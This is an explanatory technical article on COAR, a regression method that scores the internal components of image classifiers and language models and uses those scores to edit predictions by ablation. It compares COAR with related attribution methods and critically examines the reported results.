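# COAR: Predicting and Editing a Model's Outputs from Its Internal Components

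## How COAR scores the parts of a model

COAR (component attribution via regression) estimates how much each internal part of a trained machine-learning model contributes to a given prediction. The user switches off random sets of parts, many thousands of times, and records the model's output each time. A linear regression on those records then gives each part a score. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry introduced the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, posted as a preprint in April 2024 and published that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They also used the scores to choose a small number of parts to set to zero, which changed what a model got right or wrong without further training.

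### Classifiers, components and ablation

Most of the models in the paper are image classifiers, which assign each input image one label from a fixed list. A classifier computes a number, called a logit, for every label and predicts the label with the highest logit. An *example*, written $z$ in the paper, is an input together with its correct label.

Damage to a network can make a prediction much less secure without flipping it, so a bare right-or-wrong verdict would hide a good deal. Shah and colleagues mainly track the *correct-class margin* instead:

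$$f_M(z) = (\text{logit of the correct class}) - (\text{highest logit of any other class})$$

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 5 for "cat" and 3 for the runner-up, "fox", so the margin is 2. If a change inside the network reduces the margin to 0.5, the prediction is still correct, but most of the lead is gone. If the margin falls below zero, the prediction is wrong. Other measures of correctness, such as the training loss, can replace the margin.

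A neural network consists of layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Because there are millions of them, researchers rarely study them one at a time and instead group them into natural units, called *components*. In older image models, the usual component is the convolution filter, a small grid of weights that slides across an image, or across the output of an earlier layer, and produces a map of how strongly each spot matches its pattern. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many newer vision models, have attention heads, which compute how much information each position in the input should bring in from every other position.

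The analyst decides what counts as one component. Shah and colleagues describe a model as a computation graph, a network of simple functions that feed into each other, and call each function that has parameters a component. The same transformer can have several graphs, whose components may be whole attention blocks, single heads or even single parameters. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, they used the 22,720 convolution filters as components. For a vision transformer they used rows of weight matrices, and for the much larger language model Phi-2 they grouped ten weight vectors into each component to keep the total manageable.

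*Ablating* a component means overriding its parameters. The paper mostly sets them all to zero, but adding random noise to them would also count.

### From a question to a prediction task

Much earlier work on the inside of neural networks studies individual parts. Researchers have found filters that respond to curves, "knowledge neurons" tied to particular facts, and "induction heads", attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. Others start from a behaviour, such as recalling a fact or doing arithmetic, and search for the circuit, or subnetwork, that carries it out. Shah and colleagues study how changes to the components jointly change an individual prediction. Their approach doesn't require anyone to name a behaviour in advance or work out what a filter detects. It produces a number for each component but doesn't explain what the component computes or which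 other components it feeds.

COAR acknowledges that the network itself is a trivial answer to the question of how its components combine into a prediction. That answer is correct but useless, so COAR looks for a much simpler function that gives the same results as the network when someone interferes with it. COAR treats success at this as the test of understanding, because anyone who understands how the parts produce a prediction should be able to forecast the prediction after some of the parts are removed.

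Let $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_N\}$ be all the components of a model $M$, and let $C'$ be any subset of them. The *component counterfactual* $f_M(z, C')$ is the model's output on example $z$ with the components in $C'$ ablated. With nothing ablated, it is the ordinary output, $f_M(z, \emptyset)$. The *ablation vector* $\mathbf{0}_{C'}$ has one entry per component, which is 0 if the component is ablated and 1 if it is intact. If a model has four components and only the second is ablated, the vector is $(1, 0, 1, 1)$.

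A *component model* for $z$ is any function $g^{(z)}$ that takes an ablation vector and returns an estimate of the counterfactual. It could be a decision tree or another network. Shah and colleagues restrict themselves to the linear case, which they call *component attribution*:

$$f_M(z, C') \approx g^{(z)}(\mathbf{0}_{C'}) = b^{(z)} + \sum_{c_i \notin C'} w_i^{(z)}$$

The estimate is an intercept $b^{(z)}$ plus the weights of the components that remain intact. Ablating $c_i$ removes $w_i^{(z)}$ from the sum, so an intact component raises the margin if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The superscript $(z)$ shows that the weights are specific to one example. A filter that responds to striped textures may raise the margin on a photograph of a zebra and lower it on one of a horse behind a fence. The method therefore produces a separate list of weights for each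 of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

A linear formula cannot be exactly right for such a model. Each component's output passes through many later layers, and components can have an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of ablating two together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The paper calls its formula misspecified for this reason, but argues from its measurements that the linear estimates track the true counterfactuals closely enough to be useful on the networks tested.

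### Datamodels and other relatives

The same design had already worked for *datamodels*, which Ilyas, Mądry and three colleagues introduced in 2022 to predict a model's output from its training data. In a datamodel, the zeros and ones record which training examples were included. The researchers train a new model on each of many subsets, note its output on one test example, and fit a linear function from subset to output, which gives every training example a weight. In a blog post on COAR, *Decomposing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, the developers call component models the analogue of datamodels in "component space". Collecting records for COAR takes much less work, because each one requires passing an input once through an existing network rather than training a new one.

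Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this kinship into a wider scheme. They observe that researchers have tried to credit a model's behaviour to its input features, to its training data and to its components, and that separate communities arrived at much the same techniques for all three. They sort the techniques as follows:

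- Perturbation: change something and measure the effect. For components this includes activation patching, in which researchers swap a component's output between two runs of a model, and Neuron Shapley, a method from game theory that averages a neuron's contribution over many combinations of the others.
- Gradients: use calculus to estimate the effect of a change without making it. Attribution patching approximates activation patching in this way.
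- Linear approximation: fit a linear function and read the scores off its coefficients. LIME does this for input features, datamodels for training data, and COAR for components.

COAR is the only component method in the table's last category, though the boundaries between categories are loose. Zhang and colleagues point out that LIME and datamodels also perturb things to get their data. COAR does too, but unlike simpler perturbation methods, it switches off many components at once and uses regression to separate their effects.

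The simplest perturbation method is *leave-one-out*. It ablates one component, restores it, moves to the next, and scores each by the change in the output:

$$w_i^{\text{LOO}} = f_M(z, \emptyset) - f_M(z, \{c_i\})$$

The paper writes this difference in the opposite order. The order used above matches COAR's sign convention, so a useful component gets a positive score. *Gradient-times-parameter* makes a first-order estimate of the ablation's effect instead of performing the ablation. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the component's parameters by the change that ablation would make to them. Shah and colleagues note that these two methods resemble activation patching and attribution patching, but intervene on a network's parameters rather than its activations.

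### The algorithm

Before COAR can start, the user fixes the set of components, the way of ablating them, the output to track, and an ablation fraction $\alpha$, which is the share of all components to switch off at once. The procedure for one example is then:

1. Draw a random set $C_j$ of exactly $\alpha |C|$ components, with every set of that size equally likely.
2. Ablate the components in $C_j$, run the model on $z$ and record the margin.
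3. Restore the model and repeat, until there are $m$ pairs of ablation vector and margin.
4. Find the weights and intercept that fit the $m$ margins best.

"Best" means the smallest total squared error, as in any ordinary linear regression:

$$\left(w^{(z)}, b^{(z)}\right) = \arg\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( b + \mathbf{0}_{C_j}^{\top} w - f_M(z, C_j) \right)^2$$

This formula is from the preprint. The conference version of the paper by Shah and colleagues misprints the ablation vector as $\mathbf{1}_{C_j}$, although the sentence after the formula still refers to $\mathbf{0}_{C_j}$.

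The regression can tell thousands of components apart because each one is switched off in many runs, alongside a different set of others each time. For ResNet-50, the paper sets $\alpha$ to 5% and $m$ to 100,000, so each run switches off 1,136 filters, and any particular filter is off in roughly 5,000 runs. The effects of the other filters largely average out, leaving the typical difference that this one filter makes. Leave-one-out, by contrast, measures each filter only once, with all the others working.

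The procedure needs no gradients, so in principle it applies to any model with parts that can be switched off. The paper mentions random forests as well as deep networks. After switching off one random set of parts, the user can run all the examples of interest through the ablated network and save a margin for each, so the examples don't need separate ablations. The sets are sampled uniformly at random for convenience, and the paper suggests that choosing them more cleverly might reduce the number of runs needed.

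### Why ablating a component is not removing it

Shah and colleagues caution against reading the weight COAR gives a component as a measure of what the model would lose without it. A zeroed filter still sends output to the layers after it. In a ResNet, a normalisation step follows each convolution and subtracts a stored average, so a filter whose weights are all zero generally passes on a constant other than zero. Later layers were trained on varied signals from that filter and may never have received this constant in training.

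The change in the margin therefore combines the loss of whatever information the component carried with the disturbance from an unfamiliar value in its place. The disturbance can be large even when the information was worthless. COAR predicts the sum of the two effects without separating them, so its scores are specific to the ablation method, and another method may give different scores. The paper uses zeroing because it is common in the literature. It reports that COAR also yields predictive scores under a milder intervention that scales down a component's activations (the values it outputs).

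### A worked example

A model with three components is enough to show how COAR differs from leave-one-out, and also where its scores need care. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each equal 1 when the component is intact and 0 when it is ablated, and let the output be

$$f = 2\max(a, b) - c$$

Components $a$ and $b$ are redundant, since either one alone supplies the full 2 points. Component $c$ always subtracts 1 point. The intact model outputs $2 - 1 = 1$.

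Leave-one-out gives both $a$ and $b$ a score of zero, because when either is removed, the other takes over and the output stays at 1. Only $c$ gets a nonzero score, $-1$. Removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the output from 1 to $-1$, but someone who relied on these scores would conclude that both are dispensable.

For the regression, suppose first that each component is ablated independently with probability $\alpha$. In that case the weight of a component equals the average difference between the output with it and the output without it, over all random states of the others. Component $a$ makes no difference when $b$ is intact and a difference of 2 when $b$ is off, which happens with probability $\alpha$. Its weight is therefore $2\alpha$, and so is that of $b$. The weight of $c$ is $-1$ throughout. The intercept works out at $2(1-\alpha)^2$, which gives

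$$g = 2(1-\alpha)^2 + 2\alpha\, a + 2\alpha\, b - c$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ this becomes $g = 0.5 + a + b - c$. The table compares $g$ with the true output and with a leave-one-out estimate, which is the intact output minus the scores of the ablated components.

| Ablated components | True output | Regression at α = 0.5 | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| a (or b) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
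| a and b | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| a (or b) and c | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| a, b and c | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Leave-one-out is exact as long as $a$ or $b$ remains, but wrong by 2 points when both are removed. The regression is wrong by half a point in every row because no linear formula can reproduce the backup arrangement. If all eight combinations of the three components are equally likely, the regression's mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 1 for leave-one-out.

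The weights of $a$ and $b$ also depend on $\alpha$, even though the model does not change. At $\alpha = 0.1$ they are 0.2 each, and the regression predicts 0.62 when both are removed, far from the true $-1$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the weights approach the leave-one-out scores. At $\alpha = 0.9$ they are 1.8, because $b$ is usually already missing when $a$ is removed. The Shapley value, which averages over combinations of every size, would give each of them 1. Each of these figures is an average over a different population of damaged models, and none is the true importance of $a$. In COAR, the user chooses the population by setting $\alpha$.

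For real networks, COAR uses small values of $\alpha$, from 2.5% to 10%. At 5%, two given filters are off together in about one run in 400, or about 250 of the 100,000 runs on ResNet-50. If the two filters back each other up as fully as $a$ and $b$ do, each gets a weight of about a twentieth of what they supply together. COAR would detect the redundancy, which leave-one-out cannot do, but it would still give the pair little credit. Raising $\alpha$ would increase the credit, but all the measurements would then come from a more heavily damaged network.

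### What the regression leaves open

The example used independent ablation, whereas COAR switches off the same number of components in every run. With thousands of components, the two schemes produce almost the same data, but under COAR's scheme the data determine only the differences between weights, not their common level. If every run leaves exactly $K$ components intact, adding a constant $t$ to every weight and subtracting $tK$ from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged.

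The three-component model shows how this affects interpretation. Suppose every run ablates exactly one component. The weights $(0, 0, -1)$ for $a$, $b$ and $c$ with an intercept of 2 reproduce all three possible outputs, and so do the weights $(1, 1, 0)$ with an intercept of 0. The first set implies that $c$ is harmful and the others have no effect, while the second implies that $a$ and $b$ are helpful and $c$ has no effect. Both sets rank $a$ and $b$ equally, above $c$. Their forecasts differ at other ablation fractions, but by the same amount for all subsets of a given size, so the correlation between forecast and truth at that size is the same. Only the sign of an individual weight, and therefore whether the component helps or hurts, requires information beyond the data.

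Regularisation, an extra term in the regression that penalises large weights, can supply it. The printed formula for COAR has no such term, but Shah and colleagues name fast_l1, a solver from their own laboratory, for the actual computation. MadryLab's *Fast GPU-Enabled LASSO* describes fast_l1 as a tool for L1-regularised regression, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Its usage example keeps the intercept as a separate variable and runs through 100 penalties of decreasing strength, down to a millionth of the first.

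If the intercept is not penalized, any positive L1 penalty fixes the common level of the weights. Among the equally good fits, it selects the one with the smallest total absolute weight, whose median weight is zero. In the three-component model, that fit is $(0, 0, -1)$. A positive score then means that a component supports the prediction more than the median component does, which is a weaker claim than saying the model needs it. The penalty also pulls small weights towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. The stronger the penalty, the more components have a score of zero.

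## How accurately the scores predict ablations

COAR treats forecasting as the test of understanding, so its scores have to predict ablations that were not in the data used to fit them. After fitting the weights for an example $z$, Shah and colleagues draw $k$ new random sets of components, ablate each set in turn and compare the true margins with the forecasts. If $f_i$ is the true margin for the $i$-th new set and $g_i$ the forecast, the accuracy on that example is the Pearson correlation between the two:

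$$\rho(z) = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 \, \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The reported figure is the average of $\rho(z)$ over the test images. Each correlation compares different ablations on one image, so differences in difficulty between images cannot inflate it. However, correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or an error of scale, so predictions can correlate well with the true margins and still be wrong about whether a margin falls below zero.

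### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments cover two ResNets and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The smaller ResNet classifies tiny CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and the other two models classify ImageNet images. The table gives average correlations for tests that ablate the same share of components as the fitting runs.

| Model and data | Components | α | Runs (m) | COAR | Leave-one-out | Gradient-times-parameter |
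|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Neuron conductance and internal influence, two older gradient-based scores that the paper adapts to the task, do far worse and never exceed 0.11.

The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that a linear relation accounts for. COAR's correlation of 0.65 on ResNet-50 therefore means that it accounts for roughly 42% of the variance in the margin across random ablations, compared with about 12% for leave-one-out. The gap between the methods varies considerably from image to image. On five randomly picked ImageNet images, COAR's correlations range from 0.66 to 0.77 and leave-one-out's from 0.28 to 0.61.

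COAR's lead is smallest on the ViT, at 0.11, compared with 0.23 and 0.31 on the two ResNets. Even gradient-times-parameter, which ablates nothing, reaches 0.54 on the ViT. Shah and colleagues observe that ViTs tolerate zeroing better than ResNets do. A plausible explanation for the small lead is that each row of a weight matrix has a slight effect and these effects are nearly additive, so measuring them one at a time loses little accuracy.

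The comparison favours COAR in one respect, because its regression learns from the same kind of ablation that the test uses. Leave-one-out measures single ablations directly, so it is exact for those. It predicts less accurately than COAR when hundreds or thousands of components are ablated at once, and the gap widens as that number grows. On ResNet-50, doubling the fraction of components ablated in the test from 5% to 10% lowers COAR from 0.65 to 0.48 and leave-one-out from 0.34 to 0.10. On the ViT, the same change lowers COAR to 0.58 and leave-one-out to 0.39.

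When Shah and colleagues fitted one set of ResNet-50 weights at an ablation fraction of 5% and another at 10%, the first predicted light ablations better and the second predicted heavy ones better, as the redundancy example would suggest. To choose α, they checked how much random ablations reduced a model's accuracy and how well its margins still tracked those of the intact model. They wanted ablations that changed the outputs enough to learn from but left the model's behavior close to the original.

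Further tests on vision models gave similar figures. A ViT trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.65, a ResNet-50 adapted to chest X-rays reached 0.7, and CLIP, which matches images with text, came close to 0.7. The highest result, 0.85, came from a one-layer fully connected network with half of its neurons ablated. This network has no later layers where neurons could interact, so a linear formula should suit it well.

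Shah and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 experiment with a gentler intervention, halving a component's activations instead of zeroing them. They fitted these scores with 20% of the components halved, and the average correlation stayed above 0.75 for most test fractions between 1% and 40%. The halving scores also predicted the effects of zeroing. The two sets of weights were similar but not interchangeable, with cosine similarities between about 0.5 and 0.8 (1 means the same direction).

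### Early results on language models

The paper reports two preliminary tests on language models. The first uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. Predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) means choosing one label from the whole vocabulary, so the researchers could still use the correct-class margin, averaged over all the tokens in a story. They treated 64,512 weight vectors as components and used 200,000 runs at α = 2.5% to fit scores for 1,000 stories. The average correlation was 0.85.

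The second test uses the language model Phi-2 on passages and yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. With 55,552 components, 100,000 runs and the same α, the correlation averaged 0.66 over 500 questions. Neither test includes leave-one-out or any other baseline, so neither shows whether COAR is still more accurate than the baselines on language models. The correlation may be higher for GPT-2 partly because its output is averaged over a whole story, which smooths out abrupt changes at single tokens.

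The fraction of components ablated also affects the correlation. For GPT-2, scores fitted with 2.5% of components ablated reached a correlation of 0.89 when the test ablated 1%, and 0.83 when it ablated 5%. If a mismatch with the fitting runs were the only source of error, the correlation should have fallen in both tests. It rose at 1%, which suggests that lightly damaged models are easier for a linear formula to describe.

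### What the accuracy costs

For each example, leave-one-out needs one pass through the model per component, plus one through the intact model. By that count, COAR used about 22 times as many passes on ResNet-18, 4.4 times as many on ResNet-50 and 2.4 times as many on the ViT. COAR runs every image through every ablated network, so scoring all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on ResNet-50 takes 100,000 passes per image, or five billion in total. Gradient-times-parameter needs about one forward and one backward pass per image.

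Part of COAR's advantage could therefore come from the extra computation, so Shah and colleagues refitted the scores with fewer runs. COAR still beat leave-one-out with a tenth of the runs on CIFAR-10 (5,000) and a fifth on ImageNet (20,000). On CIFAR-10, that is still about twice as many runs as leave-one-out needs. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it is slightly fewer than the 22,720 passes of leave-one-out, so COAR was more accurate with less computation. The ResNet-50 fit has fewer runs than weights, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution, and the solver uses an L1 penalty to select one.

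These savings reduce the computation per example, but every new input still needs its own set of ablations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that avoids this requirement in the related problem of estimating which parts of the input text influenced a language model's answer. The usual approach to that problem resembles COAR, with pieces of text in place of components, and also fits a separate linear model for each example.

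AT2 instead learns a rule that carries over to new examples. Its clues to influence are the weights that each attention head assigns to earlier tokens. It gives every head one coefficient, and the score of a piece of text $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_h \, A_h(s)$$

Here $A_h(s)$ is head $h$'s attention to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and the coefficient $\theta_h$ sets how much that head counts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients once, from 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, which takes about 64,000 passes. They choose the coefficients that maximize the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of the deletions. A new example then needs no ablations, because the model already computes its attention weights when it generates the answer.

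On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini, AT2 performed about as well as linear models fitted separately to each example using many deletions. AT2 takes less total computation, including training, than a method that runs 32 passes per example once there are more than about 2,000 examples. It doesn't solve COAR's problem, because its coefficients measure how informative a head's attention is about the input, not how much the head contributes to the output. A counterpart for COAR would need a measurement of each component that takes little computation and predicts the component's effect on a new example, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not propose one.

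### How much a linear formula misses

More runs would not bring the correlations up to 1, because only some of the error comes from estimating thousands of weights with a limited number of runs. The rest comes from interactions between components. In ordinary least squares with $N$ weights and $m$ runs, estimation error adds very roughly $N/(m-N)$ times the variance that the best linear formula leaves unexplained. This ratio is 5% for ResNet-18, 29% for ResNet-50 and 71% for the ViT.

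Based on the measured correlations, unlimited runs would raise the correlation to about 0.76 on ResNet-18, 0.73 on ResNet-50 and 0.85 on the ViT. The same formula implies that cutting the ResNet-18 runs to a fifth should lower the correlation by 0.06, close to the drop from 0.70 to 0.65 that Shah and colleagues report. COAR's penalty reduces estimation error, so the true limits are probably somewhat lower. By these estimates, interactions between components account for nearly half of the variance on ResNet-50 but only about a quarter on the ViT, where a larger share of COAR's error comes from too few runs.

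Shah and colleagues suspected that linear models might not be expressive enough and suggested trying decision trees. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does something similar by fitting gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to the records of random ablations. It then extracts the most important interactions from the trees. The method uses the finding that, in language models, when a group of inputs has a strong joint effect, its smaller subsets usually have strong effects too.

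Most of the paper concerns words and other inputs, but one experiment applies ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers took three groups of three layers, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they set the outputs of 5,000 random subsets of heads to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions in US history. They then fitted ProxySPEX and LASSO, an L1-penalised linear regression, and used each fit to choose which heads to keep. A third method, Best-of-N, kept the best of 5,000 random subsets.

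ProxySPEX also shows how much of the behaviour is linear. Any function of heads that are switched on or off can be written as a sum of terms, one for each subset of heads. Terms for single heads are linear effects, and terms for larger subsets are interactions. Each term's squared size gives its share of the variance when every head is equally likely to be on or off. The table shows these shares and the accuracy gains that the paper reports for ProxySPEX after pruning.

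| Layers | Linear | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers | Gain with 50%, 66% and 83% of heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% | +11%, +2%, +4% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% | +6%, +1%, +5% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% | +1%, +3%, +3% |

ProxySPEX beat both rivals in every setting, though it is unclear from the text which rival the marked gains refer to. If the fitted trees describe the model well, even the best possible linear formula would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 ($\sqrt{0.51}$) in the last three layers, compared with 0.89 in the first three. A later summary, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the contribution in later layers to interactions within a layer. In the 2025 figures, these make up most of the interaction effects, but linear effects still account for slightly more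 than half of the total.

The pruning gains were largest in the first layers, even though linear effects dominate there, and small in the last layers, where interactions matter most. The test set had 111 questions, so a gain of 1% is about one question, and differences of a few per cent are weak evidence about the value of modelling interactions.

The linear shares also do not carry over directly to COAR. Switching off half of a 96-head group removes about 5% of the model's 1,024 heads, similar to COAR's usual fraction, but these come from three neighbouring layers, about 16 from each. A COAR run at 5% would remove one or two heads from every layer, so interactions within a layer would have less chance to appear. The outputs also differ, since the shares are for accuracy over 120 questions and COAR predicts the margin on a single example.

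### Backup heads

Interactions matter most when one component compensates for the removal of another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case in GPT-2-small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three "name-mover" heads that help produce the correct name, and eight backup heads that become more active when those three are removed.

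Removing the three main heads lowers the lead of the correct name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as you would expect from the heads' separate effects. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of a single component in the intact model. These measurements include its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone, so leave-one-out scores can also fail to distinguish the two.

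Their method, CoAx, starts from a set $S$ of main heads that the analyst supplies. It ablates every other head $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ removed, and scores the growth in the effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

$E$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the model's output. A head scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions, and a dormant backup head scores high.

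With the three name-movers as $S$, the researchers ranked the remaining 141 heads and checked how highly the eight known backups ranked. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. CoAx reached 0.941. The best score computed on the intact model, a refined form of attribution patching, reached 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time reached 0.603. Scores computed only on the model with $S$ removed reached at most 0.767, so comparing the two conditions improves the ranking. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

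COAR falls between these approaches, and Gong and colleagues did not test it. Its runs ablate many components together, so the proof about intact models does not apply. But it would probably give the backups small scores, as with the redundant pair in the worked example. At α = 5%, only about 12 of 100,000 runs would ablate all three main heads, although the backups do respond in part when only one or two are missing. CoAx avoids this problem by always removing the main heads, but the analyst must already know which ones they are.

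The evidence for CoAx is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In twelve further tests, Gong and colleagues compared CoAx's scores with a direct measure of how much each head repairs the damage. The rank correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12.

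## How the scores are turned into edits, and what the edits did

COAR's weights predict how a given ablation will change a prediction. Shah and colleagues also use these weights to find an ablation that will produce a chosen change. Their procedure, COAR-Edit, takes a few *target examples*, on which the model's output should change, and some *reference examples*, on which it should stay the same. It returns a list of components to set to zero.

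The paper calls an edit $C_{\text{edit}}$ $(\epsilon, \delta)$-effective if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[\,|f_M(z, C_{\text{edit}}) - f_M(z, \emptyset)|\,\big] \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\,|f_M(z, C_{\text{edit}}) - f_M(z, \emptyset)|\,\big] \ge \delta$$

On average, the ablation must change the output by at most $\epsilon$ on reference data and by at least $\delta$ on target data. A ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters has $2^{22{,}720}$ possible edits, far too many to try, so COAR-Edit needs the attribution weights to choose which filters to ablate.

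### From weights to a list of components

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit COAR weights for every target example in $S_T$ and every reference example in $S_R$.
2. For each component $c_i$, compute a two-sample t-statistic from those weights:

$$\tau(c_i) = \frac{\mu_i(S_T) - \mu_i(S_R)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(S_T)}{|S_T|} + \dfrac{\sigma_i^2(S_R)}{|S_R|}}}$$

3. To raise the output on the targets, ablate the $k$ components with the lowest $\tau$. To lower it, ablate the $k$ components with the highest.
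4. Choose $k$ by checking the edited model on validation data.

Here $\mu_i(S)$ is the average weight of $c_i$ over the examples in $S$, $\sigma_i^2(S)$ is the variance of that weight, and $|S|$ is the number of examples. Ablating a component with a negative weight should raise the margin.

The statistic favours consistent effects over large ones. Suppose filter A has weights of −0.04, −0.06, −0.05 and −0.05 on four target images, and filter B has weights of −0.30, 0.10, −0.20 and 0.00. On four reference images, each filter's weights average zero and have the same spread as on the target images. Ablating B should raise the target margin by 0.10 on average, twice as much as ablating A. But $\tau$ is −10 for A and −0.9 for B, so COAR-Edit would ablate A first.

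COAR-Edit uses $\tau$ only to rank components, without setting a significance threshold. Statisticians normally use this statistic to test whether two averages differ, but a conventional threshold would be of little help with so many components. Even if no filter in ResNet-50 truly distinguished the two sets, a test at the 5% level would select more than 1,000 filters by chance.

COAR's data don't determine the common level of the weights, but taking a difference cancels any error in that level that is the same for every example. However, a component that supports the references and has no effect on the targets also gets a negative score. Ablating it would only do harm, so the validation check in the last step is essential.

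Shah and colleagues used COAR-Edit to find out whether the weights are useful in practice and whether large models can be changed in a targeted way without gradient information. In the conference version, they describe the editing tests as a proof of concept. They do not present COAR-Edit as the best way to edit a model, and they think ablation alone probably isn't the best way either.

### The results and a missing comparison

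The table lists the main results. Percentages are accuracies before and after the edit.

| Aim of the edit | Model | Ablated | Target data | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one image | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 filters | wrong → right | average margin unchanged |
| Forget "chain-link fence" | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 8 filters | 66% → 20% | overall accuracy unchanged |
| Help the worst group, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 210 filters | 64% → 83% | overall accuracy no lower |
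| Help the worst group, CelebA | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 26 filters | 47% → 85% | overall accuracy down 5 points |
| Disable a backdoor trigger | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 25 filters | 37% → 84% | 89% → 88% without the trigger |
| Resist misleading text, synthetic | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 weight rows | 51% → 89% | accuracy without text unchanged |
| Resist misleading text, real | CLIP ViT-B/16 | the same 300 | 54% → 86% | accuracy without text unchanged |

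Neither the preprint nor the conference paper, including its appendices, compares these edits with ones based on leave-one-out or gradient-times-parameter scores. Either kind of score could replace COAR's weights in the formula for $\tau$.

The omission matters because the edits are small. COAR outperformed leave-one-out in tests that ablated at least 5% of the components. With only three or eight filters to find, leave-one-out might do nearly as well with less computation. The experiments show that COAR's weights are good enough to find useful edits, but not that its advantage in predicting the effects of large ablations leads to better edits.

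The number of examples used for some of the edits is also unclear. For Waterbirds, the main text gives 20 images from each group, while the appendix gives 10 targets and 10 references. For the backdoor, the preprint gives ten pairs of images and the conference version gives five, while the appendix in both versions refers first to ten examples and then to "these two". For CLIP, the main text gives 15 pairs and the appendix gives 25. All of these numbers are small, so the claim that COAR-Edit needs little data holds whichever are right.

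### Correcting one image

ResNet-50 misclassifies one ImageNet photograph of a ballpoint pen as "keyboard". Shah and colleagues used this image as the only target and 50 random ImageNet images as references. Ablating three filters, about 0.01% of the total, corrected the prediction.

A single target has no variance, so here $\tau$ compares the filter's weight on the pen with its usual range on the references. It does not account for the error in estimating that weight, which averaging over several targets would reduce.

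The average margin stayed the same on the training and validation sets, but some individual margins changed a lot, mostly on pen-like objects. Among the validation images that Shah and colleagues show, the largest rise was 3.59 and the largest fall was 5.44. A fall of that size can make a secure prediction wrong. Margins on images that looked nothing like the pen did not change. Fifty random reference images from 1,000 classes will usually include no ballpoint pen, so they provide almost no information about this kind of damage. Adding some from related classes would be an obvious remedy.

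The researchers then made a separate edit for every validation image that the model got wrong, starting from the original model each time. They were able to correct every error. Accuracy fell from 75.36% to a median of 75.18% on the validation set, and from 86.09% to a median of 85.93% on the training set. Since the validation set has 50,000 images, a typical edit corrects one image but leaves the model with about 90 fewer correct answers overall. This makes the procedure a poor way to improve a classifier, even though it reliably finds filters that determine a particular prediction.

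Shah and colleagues report that these edits mainly affect the last layers, noting that over 25% of the ablated filters come from the final convolutions of the last three blocks. Those three layers contain 6,144 of the 22,720 filters, or 27%, so a random choice would give about the same share. The rest of their ranking is better evidence, because the smaller layers in those blocks have only 512 filters each but supply more of the ablated filters than most of the 1,024-filter layers in the preceding group.

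The procedure can also introduce errors. Ablating the filters with the highest $\tau$ made the model misclassify chosen images it had previously got right.

### Impairing one class

To make the same network forget the class "chain-link fence", Shah and colleagues used 10 images of fences as targets and 50 random images as references, and ablated the eight filters with the highest scores. Accuracy on fences fell by 46 points, and accuracy on the other classes stayed roughly constant.

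The edit weakens the model's ability to recognise fences but does not remove it. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the edited model still recognises about 10 of the fences. Guessing among 1,000 classes would rarely get even one right. The experiment did not test whether brief retraining would restore the lost accuracy, so it is weak evidence that the model has lost its information about the class.

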